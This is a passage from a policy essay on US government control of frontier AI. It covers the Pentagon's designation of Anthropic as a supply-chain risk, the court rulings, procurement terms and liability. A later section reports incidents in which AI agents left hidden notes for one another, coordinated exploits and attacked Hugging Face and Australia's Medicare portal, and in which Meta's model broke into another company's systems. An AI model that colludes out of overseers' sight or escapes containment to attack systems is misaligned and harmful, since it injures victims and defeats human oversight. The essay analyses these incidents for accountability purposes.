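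The agreement should also cover withdrawal of access. The United States could promise to give allies 14 days' notice before cutting off approved organisations, except in an emergency, and to explain any emergency cut-off to the allied government within a day or two. The notice would give defenders time to finish urgent repairs or move to another model. American officials would still decide what counts as an emergency, and a later administration could drop the promise unless Congress had written it into law. European agencies would still be sending sensitive code to a company that has to obey American orders. An ally that can't accept this will have to use a weaker model on its own computers.

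## Limits on what the government may do with the model

Allied governments worry that Washington will cut them off from a model they rely on. The Pentagon has a similar worry about developers, because a company that supplies a model can also set terms for its use. In 2026, a disagreement over two such terms led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a national security risk.

A usage restriction is a limit that the developer writes into the contract. A safeguard acts on the model or its answers, and a law binds officials whichever model they use. If an agency wanted a model to search the location records of millions of Americans, a usage restriction would make the search a breach of contract, a safeguard might make the model refuse, and a law might make the search a crime. If the law allows the search and the model doesn't refuse, only the contract prohibits it.

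### How the limits work on classified networks

A developer can't enforce its terms on the Pentagon's classified networks by reading traffic or closing accounts, as it can on an ordinary hosted service. The clearest account of what it can do there is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August 2026. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. After delivery, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use.

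| Limit | On an ordinary hosted service | With Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Usage restriction | Anthropic can look for breaches and close the account | Anthropic can't see breaches, so it relies on the customer to comply |
| Training | The model refuses some requests | Training still shapes the answers, but Anthropic adapts the model to government work |
| Classifiers and monitoring | They can block a request immediately | Monitoring records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
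| Law | It applies to every user | It applies equally, but few outsiders could learn of a breach |

An officer who used Claude Gov for a banned purpose would therefore get an answer, unless Anthropic had trained the model to refuse. If Anthropic found out, perhaps from a contractor or a newspaper, it could complain, sue or decline to supply the next version. The restriction is a much weaker control than one would expect from the fight over it, but it still has some value, because government lawyers read contracts and many officials won't approve something their own contract forbids.

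Trained refusals work without anyone watching, but like classifiers, they can't reliably identify who is asking. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A contract can exempt disease researchers in one sentence, but exempting them from trained refusals may require a separate version of the model.

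### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human control. The Pentagon accepted both bans for a long time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

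That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* dates this demand to September, citing the company's court petition. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

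Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, Amodei argued partly from the model's behavior. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

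At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

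Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of his announcement.

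Michael set out the formal case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that it wanted a say in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this complaint to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

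### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend one designation while it heard the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. In California, Lin had already suspended the other designation, along with Trump's order to federal agencies. The final rulings came a month apart and reached opposite results.

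| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Notice | The Pentagon should have heard Anthropic before acting | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic was able to respond later |
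| Why Hegseth acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld by two judges to one |

The laws' definitions explain much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and new versions.

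The majority is right that the military needs updates, and tests before installation could miss a behaviour a developer had hidden well. But every developer poses this danger. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If training a model is enough to make its developer a potential manipulator, the 2018 law could reach every AI company that sells to the Pentagon.

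Judge Karen Henderson dissented partly for this reason. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. She thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of a restriction. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, similarly criticises the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

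Lin has the better explanation of Hegseth's broadest order. Anthropic's refusal to sign a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a boot maker should have to stop too. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The court's explanation is more plausible for that exclusion, since Anthropic had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

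On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The government's argument is hard to accept because the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier over terms the supplier openly insists on.

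Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader bans than the two Anthropic insisted on keeping. He may have been describing its older terms, but Anthropic had offered to drop most of those months earlier.

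Contractors have to act before the courts agree. Lin's ruling removed one designation, but the other still applies, so a company that uses Claude in its work for the Pentagon could lose that work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Lin's order describes a leaked memo to staff in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", and called much of their public messaging lies. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his word alone is weak evidence.

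A safety layer would be a technical control, more like a classifier than a usage restriction. It could protect people better than Anthropic's contract did, because it could act on requests that nobody outside the Pentagon sees. Its strength would depend on who runs it, who can switch it off, and which requests it blocks.

Hegseth's January memorandum gives some reason to share Amodei's doubts. If OpenAI's contract follows it, the Pentagon may use the model for anything lawful, and a layer can block only unlawful uses without breaching the contract. Surveillance that government lawyers consider legal would go ahead. A limit that repeats the law still has some use, since it gives the company grounds to object when officials break the law, and a classifier might stop an illegal request before anyone is harmed. But it does not prevent mass surveillance that the law allows, which was Anthropic's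 concern.

Given Hegseth's memorandum, the layer probably leaves the Pentagon free to do what it considers lawful. He objected to companies having a veto over military operations, so he would be unlikely to accept a layer that blocked lawful uses. Such a layer would come much closer to a veto than a contract term that Anthropic couldn't enforce.

### The government's argument

The case for refusing usage restrictions runs roughly as follows:

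1. Voters can hold elected officials responsible for the use of force, but they can't vote out a company.
2. A usage restriction lets a company forbid an operation that the law allows.
3. In an emergency, soldiers could die because of that restriction.
4. The military should therefore use only models that it may use for any lawful purpose.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche similarly says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

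Anthropic's defenders can accept the first premise and answer that officials remain in charge, because they choose what to buy. The two restrictions are hardly a veto in the ordinary sense, since both sides signed them. The Pentagon used Claude Gov under both for about a year, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to buy from OpenAI instead if it changes its mind.

This reply is weaker once the military depends on the model. If contractors have built Claude into many of their products, the Pentagon can't replace it quickly and may not know which products use it. The D.C. Circuit thought that examining every use by every prime contractor would be slow, costly and uncertain. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by requiring contractors to tell it which models they use and to keep a substitute ready, which would also help if a supplier went bankrupt.

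The restrictions can't stop a commander from using the model in an emergency, because Anthropic can't switch it off. The emergency argument sounds like the strongest one against the restrictions, but it misunderstands how they work. Suppose drones are approaching a base too fast for soldiers to approve each shot, and the commander wants an AI system to choose the targets. Michael says Anthropic told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Nobody would want a commander to make that call during an attack, but the commander could use the model without calling, and lawyers could argue about the contract later.

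A model that refused because of its training, or that chose the wrong targets, would be a much more serious problem for the commander. Permission for "any lawful use" fixes neither. The parties could deal with the contractual problem by allowing emergency exceptions without prior approval, provided the Pentagon reported each one afterwards. Officials might stretch the definition of an emergency, but they would still have to explain each exception.

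The Pentagon could run a model whose weights it holds, as could allies that fear being cut off, though it might have to accept a weaker one. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that models with published weights give a state more control, but notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from Chinese institutions. The Pentagon would have reason to hesitate before using those.

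### The developer's argument

Anthropic argues first that the law lags behind what AI can do. Privacy often depends on the cost of labour as well as on law. If an analyst needs an hour to compile a profile of one person's life from legally available records, profiling 300 million people would take 150,000 analysts a full year. A model could do much of that work instead. A law written when the labour was unaffordable might not forbid such profiling, because legislators had no reason to think anyone would try it.

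The obvious answer is for Congress to change the law. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that forbids mass surveillance now could later forbid something valuable. These are strong reasons not to let companies decide permanently what governments may do, but weaker reasons to oppose a temporary limit. Until Congress acts, either the supplier or the agency that wants to do the surveillance has to decide.

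A contract is a poor substitute for a law because it binds only one customer, and it protects nobody if that customer switches to a supplier with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and others are willing to sell to the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal may keep Claude out of mass surveillance without preventing any surveillance. A developer can still reasonably refuse to take part, but the public gains much less than the prominence of the dispute suggests.

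Anthropic's second argument is that the maker knows where its model is unreliable. Without questioning the Pentagon's military expertise, Amodei told it that the limits came from "how these particular models behave." The government can reply that it tests models itself and knows far more about combat. A manufacturer with evidence of a defect should tell its customer, but the customer usually decides whether to accept the risk.

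That reply works better when the customer bears the risk. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the harm falls on passengers who had no chance to review the test results. Still, unreliability justifies a restriction only while it lasts, so Anthropic should loosen its limit on weapons as the evidence of reliability improves. Unreliability can't justify a lasting ban on mass surveillance either. Anthropic needs its argument about the law to support that ban, since a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more effective.

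Anthropic also argues that it shouldn't have to sell its product for every purpose. This is hard to dispute unless the government issues an order under a law such as the Defense Production Act, and AFPI doesn't dispute it. But the Pentagon doesn't have to buy the product either. Both sides' arguments therefore allow a simple solution, which is for the Pentagon to end the contract and find another supplier.

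How far the Pentagon may go in keeping Claude out of other companies' work is still in dispute. It has a good reason to exclude Claude from a contractor's weapons software if the contract terms would forbid the weapon's intended use, but a much weaker reason to exclude it from the contractor's billing. If every supplier must accept "any lawful use" or face designation, only companies that can afford to lose all their defence business can refuse.

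A Trump-aligned think tank has also used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier models against the company, citing them in a November brief opposing a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings are a reason to be careful with every frontier model, including those from developers who say less. Treating them as evidence against the company that gives them would discourage developers from disclosing risks, and the government would then know less about what it buys.

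### The NSA and Mythos Preview

In April, weeks after the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, the press reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Developments Today, citing TechCrunch and Axios, says the agency mainly used it to scan for exploitable vulnerabilities. Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA had not confirmed the report. Lin's order also cites press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so if the reports are right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while older ones were being removed elsewhere in the department.

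In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which allowed them to keep using Claude into September. Letting them finish work they had already started made sense, but adding a more capable model from the same company during those months is much harder to reconcile with the order.

In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch flaws. This distinction has some merit. If Anthropic stopped supplying Mythos, the NSA's search for flaws would suffer, but no soldier would lose a weapon mid-battle. Scanning software also crosses neither of Anthropic's red lines. The government can therefore want Mythos for cyber defence and still object to restrictions on models used in weapons.

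The NSA's use weakens the case for excluding everything Anthropic makes. The D.C. Circuit accepted a complete exclusion because judging each use separately would take too long, but someone had apparently judged this one separately. The NSA's use is also hard to reconcile with Michael's fear that a hostile company might hide something in its model, because a sabotaged model searching government networks for flaws could fail to report the one an enemy wants to use. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

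The reports are also awkward for Anthropic, which kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its offensive abilities and then apparently supplied it to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. The reported scans could cover the NSA's own systems or someone else's. Even scans of foreign systems might not have broken Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which as of January allowed offensive cyber operations. If the model runs as Claude Gov does, Anthropic can't tell which systems the NSA is scanning, so its knowledge of the model's weaknesses doesn't help much.

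### The June memorandum and the GSA's terms

On 6 June, four days after Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. The ban gives Anthropic little, although it sounds like a concession. The word "unauthorized" may require officials to get approval for some legal surveillance, but they could still approve surveillance of the whole population if no law forbids it.

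The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted "inconsistent with" its policy. Klare sees this as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. Ending a contract is more proportionate than branding a company a security risk, and the requirement of repeated conduct gives suppliers some protection. But the standard depends on the administration's current policy, so a term that was acceptable when a supplier signed its contract could later become a reason to end it. The memorandum's requirement for rigorous testing is more useful, because it could give the military its own evidence of how reliable a model is instead of leaving it to rely on the developer's opinion.

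Civilian agencies often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which has taken a more practical approach to control. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October and applies when an agency buys such a model and submits government data to it or gets data from it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a model.
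- If the model's provider retires it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make its best efforts to provide the successor.
- It must report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours and then send daily updates until it resolves them.
- Unless the agency expressly agrees, the contractor may not use government data to train or improve models for anyone else.
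- When the contract ends, it must help the agency move its data and delete any versions of the model customised for the government.

These terms address an ordinary form of the Pentagon's fear, that a supplier might change or withdraw a model its customer depends on. With 30 days' notice, an agency can test the new version or prepare to leave. The clause doesn't give the government the underlying model, so a provider can still retire it. A contractor that builds on another company's model may also have trouble learning of changes in time. But notice and an easy exit would protect most agencies better than permission for "any lawful use", which is useless if the model is no longer available.

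On 27 October, Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal that gives federal, state, local and tribal bodies a 40% discount on Claude. Business Today reports that the deal covers all three branches of the federal government and includes approved systems for sensitive but unclassified work. It has no minimum spend and extends an earlier $1-per-user offer for federal agencies that was due to expire four days later. Anthropic estimates the deal could save the government $1 billion.

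The agreement leaves the Pentagon's remaining designation in place. A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude at a discount to handle sensitive documents, while a defence contractor that uses the same model in its Pentagon work risks losing that work. Michael said in his memorandum that the company itself was hostile and might hide something in its models. If he were right, civilian agencies would need protection too, and the government could not defend this difference in treatment by saying that the restrictions matter only to the military.

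## Who answers for the decisions and for the harm

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation in court, and the judges had to explain publicly why they upheld it or struck it down. Most other decisions about restricted models get no such review. A security firm that doesn't make the White House's partner list, for example, has nobody to complain to.

Answering for a decision means giving reasons to someone who can change it, while answering for harm means paying for it or at least stopping the conduct that caused it. Someone can owe one without the other. Suppose officials carefully vet a bank and approve it as a trusted partner, and a bank employee then uses the model to steal from a rival. The officials may have made a good decision given what they knew, but the rival has still lost its money. In June 2026, officials took Fable 5 off the market without showing that anyone had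 used it to cause harm, but they still owe its customers an explanation.

### Who decides and who can object

| Decision | Who decides | Who gets notice | Who can appeal | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a covered frontier model | NSA director, after consulting other officials | The developer, "as appropriate" | Executive Order 14409 provides no appeal | Neither the threshold nor a list of models |
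| Admitting a trusted partner | Developer and officials, in proportions that vary | No rule requires notice | A rejected organisation has no appeal | No government criteria |
| Restricting a model under export law | Commerce Department | The company that receives the letter | The company or a customer can sue, on narrow grounds | Nothing, unless someone releases the letter |
| Releasing a model | Developer | Nobody, under federal law | Nobody | The developer's own safety documents |
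| Excluding a supplier from Pentagon work | Secretary of War | The supplier | The supplier, in court | The courts' opinions |

Companies have limited grounds to sue over an export order. The 2018 export act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company therefore can't win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable. It has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, as Anthropic's customer Legion tried to do.

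In the Pentagon case, government lawyers had to make awkward concessions about Hegseth's ban, which shows how much a court can find out. Nobody has been able to question officials in the same way about the partner list.

### The unpublished framework and the silent testing centre

Officials decided in August to show the testing framework only to companies that might take part. Forlini found it unclear whether they did this to protect national security, to avoid advice from outside experts or for some other reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the choice "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

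The rules may also be vague. According to a person familiar with the August briefing, cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", but doesn't clearly define either term. The classified benchmark may be more precise. If it isn't, the secrecy mostly hides how much discretion officials have. Publishing that would be embarrassing but would do little to help an enemy.

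Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says the public can't assess the quality of the benchmarks or see who is helping to shape the framework. Officials could keep the test problems secret and still publish how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. De Mooy wants them to publish these figures every year.

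CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. De Mooy says the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop within days of the June order. The halt is well established, but the claim that the administration told CAISI to stop rests on those reports. Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The centre is poorly placed to resist pressure because it has a $10 million budget and an acting director who also runs its parent institute. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press about the White House's request for informal reports. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued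 American leadership.

People who hope this connection will give the centre influence have a point. Even an independent testing centre can't do much with its findings if nobody in power listens to it. UK AISI is part of a government department, and its work has still been useful.

The main difference with the British institute is that it publishes its findings. Officials who receive informal reports can ask for changes before anyone else knows what the finding was, but to soften a published finding they have to contradict it openly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the centre and would also bring it closer to power, by having its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official. This seems a much better way to gain influence, because the arrangement would be formal, under a law that defined the centre's powers, and developers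 would have to disclose what it found and how they responded.

American car safety works roughly like this. The Associated Press notes that government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. A car maker can dispute a bad result, but if it asked the White House to keep the result quiet, it would risk buyers finding out.

### The conflict between testing, approving and buying

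A government that tests models, controls access to them and also buys them has reasons to judge them too harshly or too kindly. An agency in a contract dispute with a developer could use a bad test result to put pressure on the developer. An agency that relies on a model would lose it if testers found it unsafe, so the agency has a reason to hope they don't.

Recent appointments make the first danger more plausible. National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, and the Associated Press reports that Emil Michael, who represented the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, is also a member. Michael knows a lot about how the military uses these models, and there is no public evidence that he has influenced a test. But if the government restricts Anthropic's next model, the company will reasonably wonder whether the reason was the model itself or the old dispute.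 Without a published assessment, officials couldn't easily prove that the model was the reason.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments present model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, and so push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, similarly argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

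Under OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it would not approve or block them. As customers, federal agencies would be limited to models that had gone through a recognised evaluation. This division is sensible for ordinary releases, and it obviously suits OpenAI, which would keep the final decision. It leaves open who would stop a developer from releasing a model despite an alarming evaluation.

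### The Hugging Face breach and the Medicare portal

When a customer misuses a model, the customer is the first to blame. In the two best-known incidents of 2026, no customer had misused a model. OpenAI built the models, ran them and was responsible for keeping them contained.

The first incident began about two months before anyone outside OpenAI noticed. In early May, agents working on the evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan relays an account of a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers, according to which the notes grew into a message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. In July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After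 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach the company's servers. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

Those two months matter for blame because the notes were on OpenAI's own systems, and someone who read them in May or June might have stopped the attack. But the notes were probably a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and they look more alarming now than they would have at the time.

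In the second incident, described by the Federation of American Scientists, an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, ten to forty days later. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had reached. But even an incomplete early warning is useful, because it lets the victim preserve its records and look for damage.

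A company that sells a model to an American civilian agency must now report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours. Australia had no such term to rely on, because no contract covered an agent it had never agreed to let in. Victims of an escaped model will often have no contract with the developer, so any duty to tell them quickly has to come from a law or from the developer's own promise.

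OpenAI made such a promise on 16 September, six days after it told Australia. Its new disclosure framework favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters also reports that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

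The White House framework would probably not have prevented either incident. Officials want to see models that are nearly ready for release, and the Hugging Face agents escaped during internal testing of earlier models. A developer can therefore run its most dangerous experiments before the government's 30 days begin.

Outside testers can also cause harm. Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a safety evaluation. According to Nolan, the security company Irregular had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access it shouldn't have had. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. If the victim sued, it might blame Irregular for the configuration and Meta for not checking it. Government testers could face the same questions, since UK AISI itself was running the models that targeted real people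 in July.

### Does government approval shift the blame?

No federal law says who pays when a frontier model causes harm, so American courts would mostly apply ordinary state law. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable harm. (Whether a hosted model also counts as a "product", which would bring stricter rules, is unsettled.)

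If a criminal used the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often reject this defence when the crime was the very danger the developer should have guarded against. A developer that has published warnings about hacking can hardly claim that hacking was unforeseeable, though it can argue that its safeguards were reasonable. If the model acted by itself, the developer has no criminal to blame, and because nobody can sue the model, the people who built or ran it have to answer for the harm.

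Under a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading agents' internal notes costs $2 million a year and reduces the chance of a $100 million break-in from 6% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected $5 million in losses, so skipping it is careless.

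Government testing matters here as evidence of the risk. If CAISI had examined the system and estimated the risk at 1% without the precaution, reading the notes could have prevented at most $1 million in expected harm, and the developer could reasonably have skipped it. But the developer can't rely on that estimate if it has information the testers don't, so a clean test result in June would have been a poor defence for a company that already had the agents' notes on its servers.

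Federal approval gives a company broader protection from lawsuits only when Congress provides it by statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe, because a statute overrode state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved the label. Executive Order 14409 is not a statute and does not mention liability, so a developer that goes through its review is in a weaker legal position than either company was.

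Developers have a better defence when the government is the customer. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier of military equipment generally escapes liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The defence might cover a model that a developer adapted to detailed Pentagon instructions, but officials putting a hospital on a list would not extend it to the developer's sales to that hospital.

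If government approval of a customer did shift liability away from the developer, much of that liability would fall on nobody. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some kinds of carelessness by its employees, but it exempts decisions that involve policy judgement, and choosing trusted partners is probably such a decision. A victim could then be unable to recover damages from either the developer or the government.

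Developers should therefore stay responsible for harm even when officials have had a say. The exception is harm that officials caused by overruling the developer, for example if they locked its engineers out of the model during a review and delayed an urgent fix. OpenAI accepted most of this in its June proposal. It wrote that developers should remain responsible for deployment decisions and that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", although "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections.

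Two bills would make the developer's liability clearer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Both would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices.

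The complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that some agents allegedly reached foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and that others gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. No court has tested these claims.

The first of Bonta's two legal arguments is that OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about its safety. This is probably the easier one to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight. Two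 months of unnoticed messages between agents would be hard to reconcile with that assurance.

The second argument is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond its original subjects, such as blocked roads and polluted air. A California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court overturned one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. California is therefore a relatively favorable state for the argument, but Bonta still has to show how an attack on one company's servers harmed Californians in general.

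OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support this, but the defence is weak because a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI also says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA, Bonta says in his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A judge can settle that dispute by ordering OpenAI to produce documents, which could make the case valuable to the public even if California loses.

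Bonta's lawsuit won't directly help the victims, because the money he wants would not compensate Hugging Face or Australia. But it shows that a state can act without a new AI law. The main federal bill, as originally written, would probably have allowed the lawsuit, because it leaves generally applicable state law in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

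### What the proposed remedies would have changed in June

The June order is a useful test of the proposed remedies. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes, no technical details and no stated way to get its models back. The table shows where each remedy stood in early December and what it would have changed.

| Remedy | Status | Effect on the June order |
|---|---|---|
| De Mooy's five questions | A published proposal | Written reasons, a path out and an appeal |
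| FRONTIER Act | In the House since 23 July, under revision | Written basis, a hearing, court review and an expiry date |
| Great American AI Act | A draft of 4 June, since split into 11 bills | More money for testing, no new limit on Commerce |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Law, enforceable from August 2026 on the original timetable | None |
| Federally funded assessors | A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists | Possibly a second opinion on the bypass |
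| State safety and audit laws | California's in force, New York's from January 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 | None |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September, voluntary | None on officials |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreements announced in November, reports to come | None, since the models were Anthropic's |

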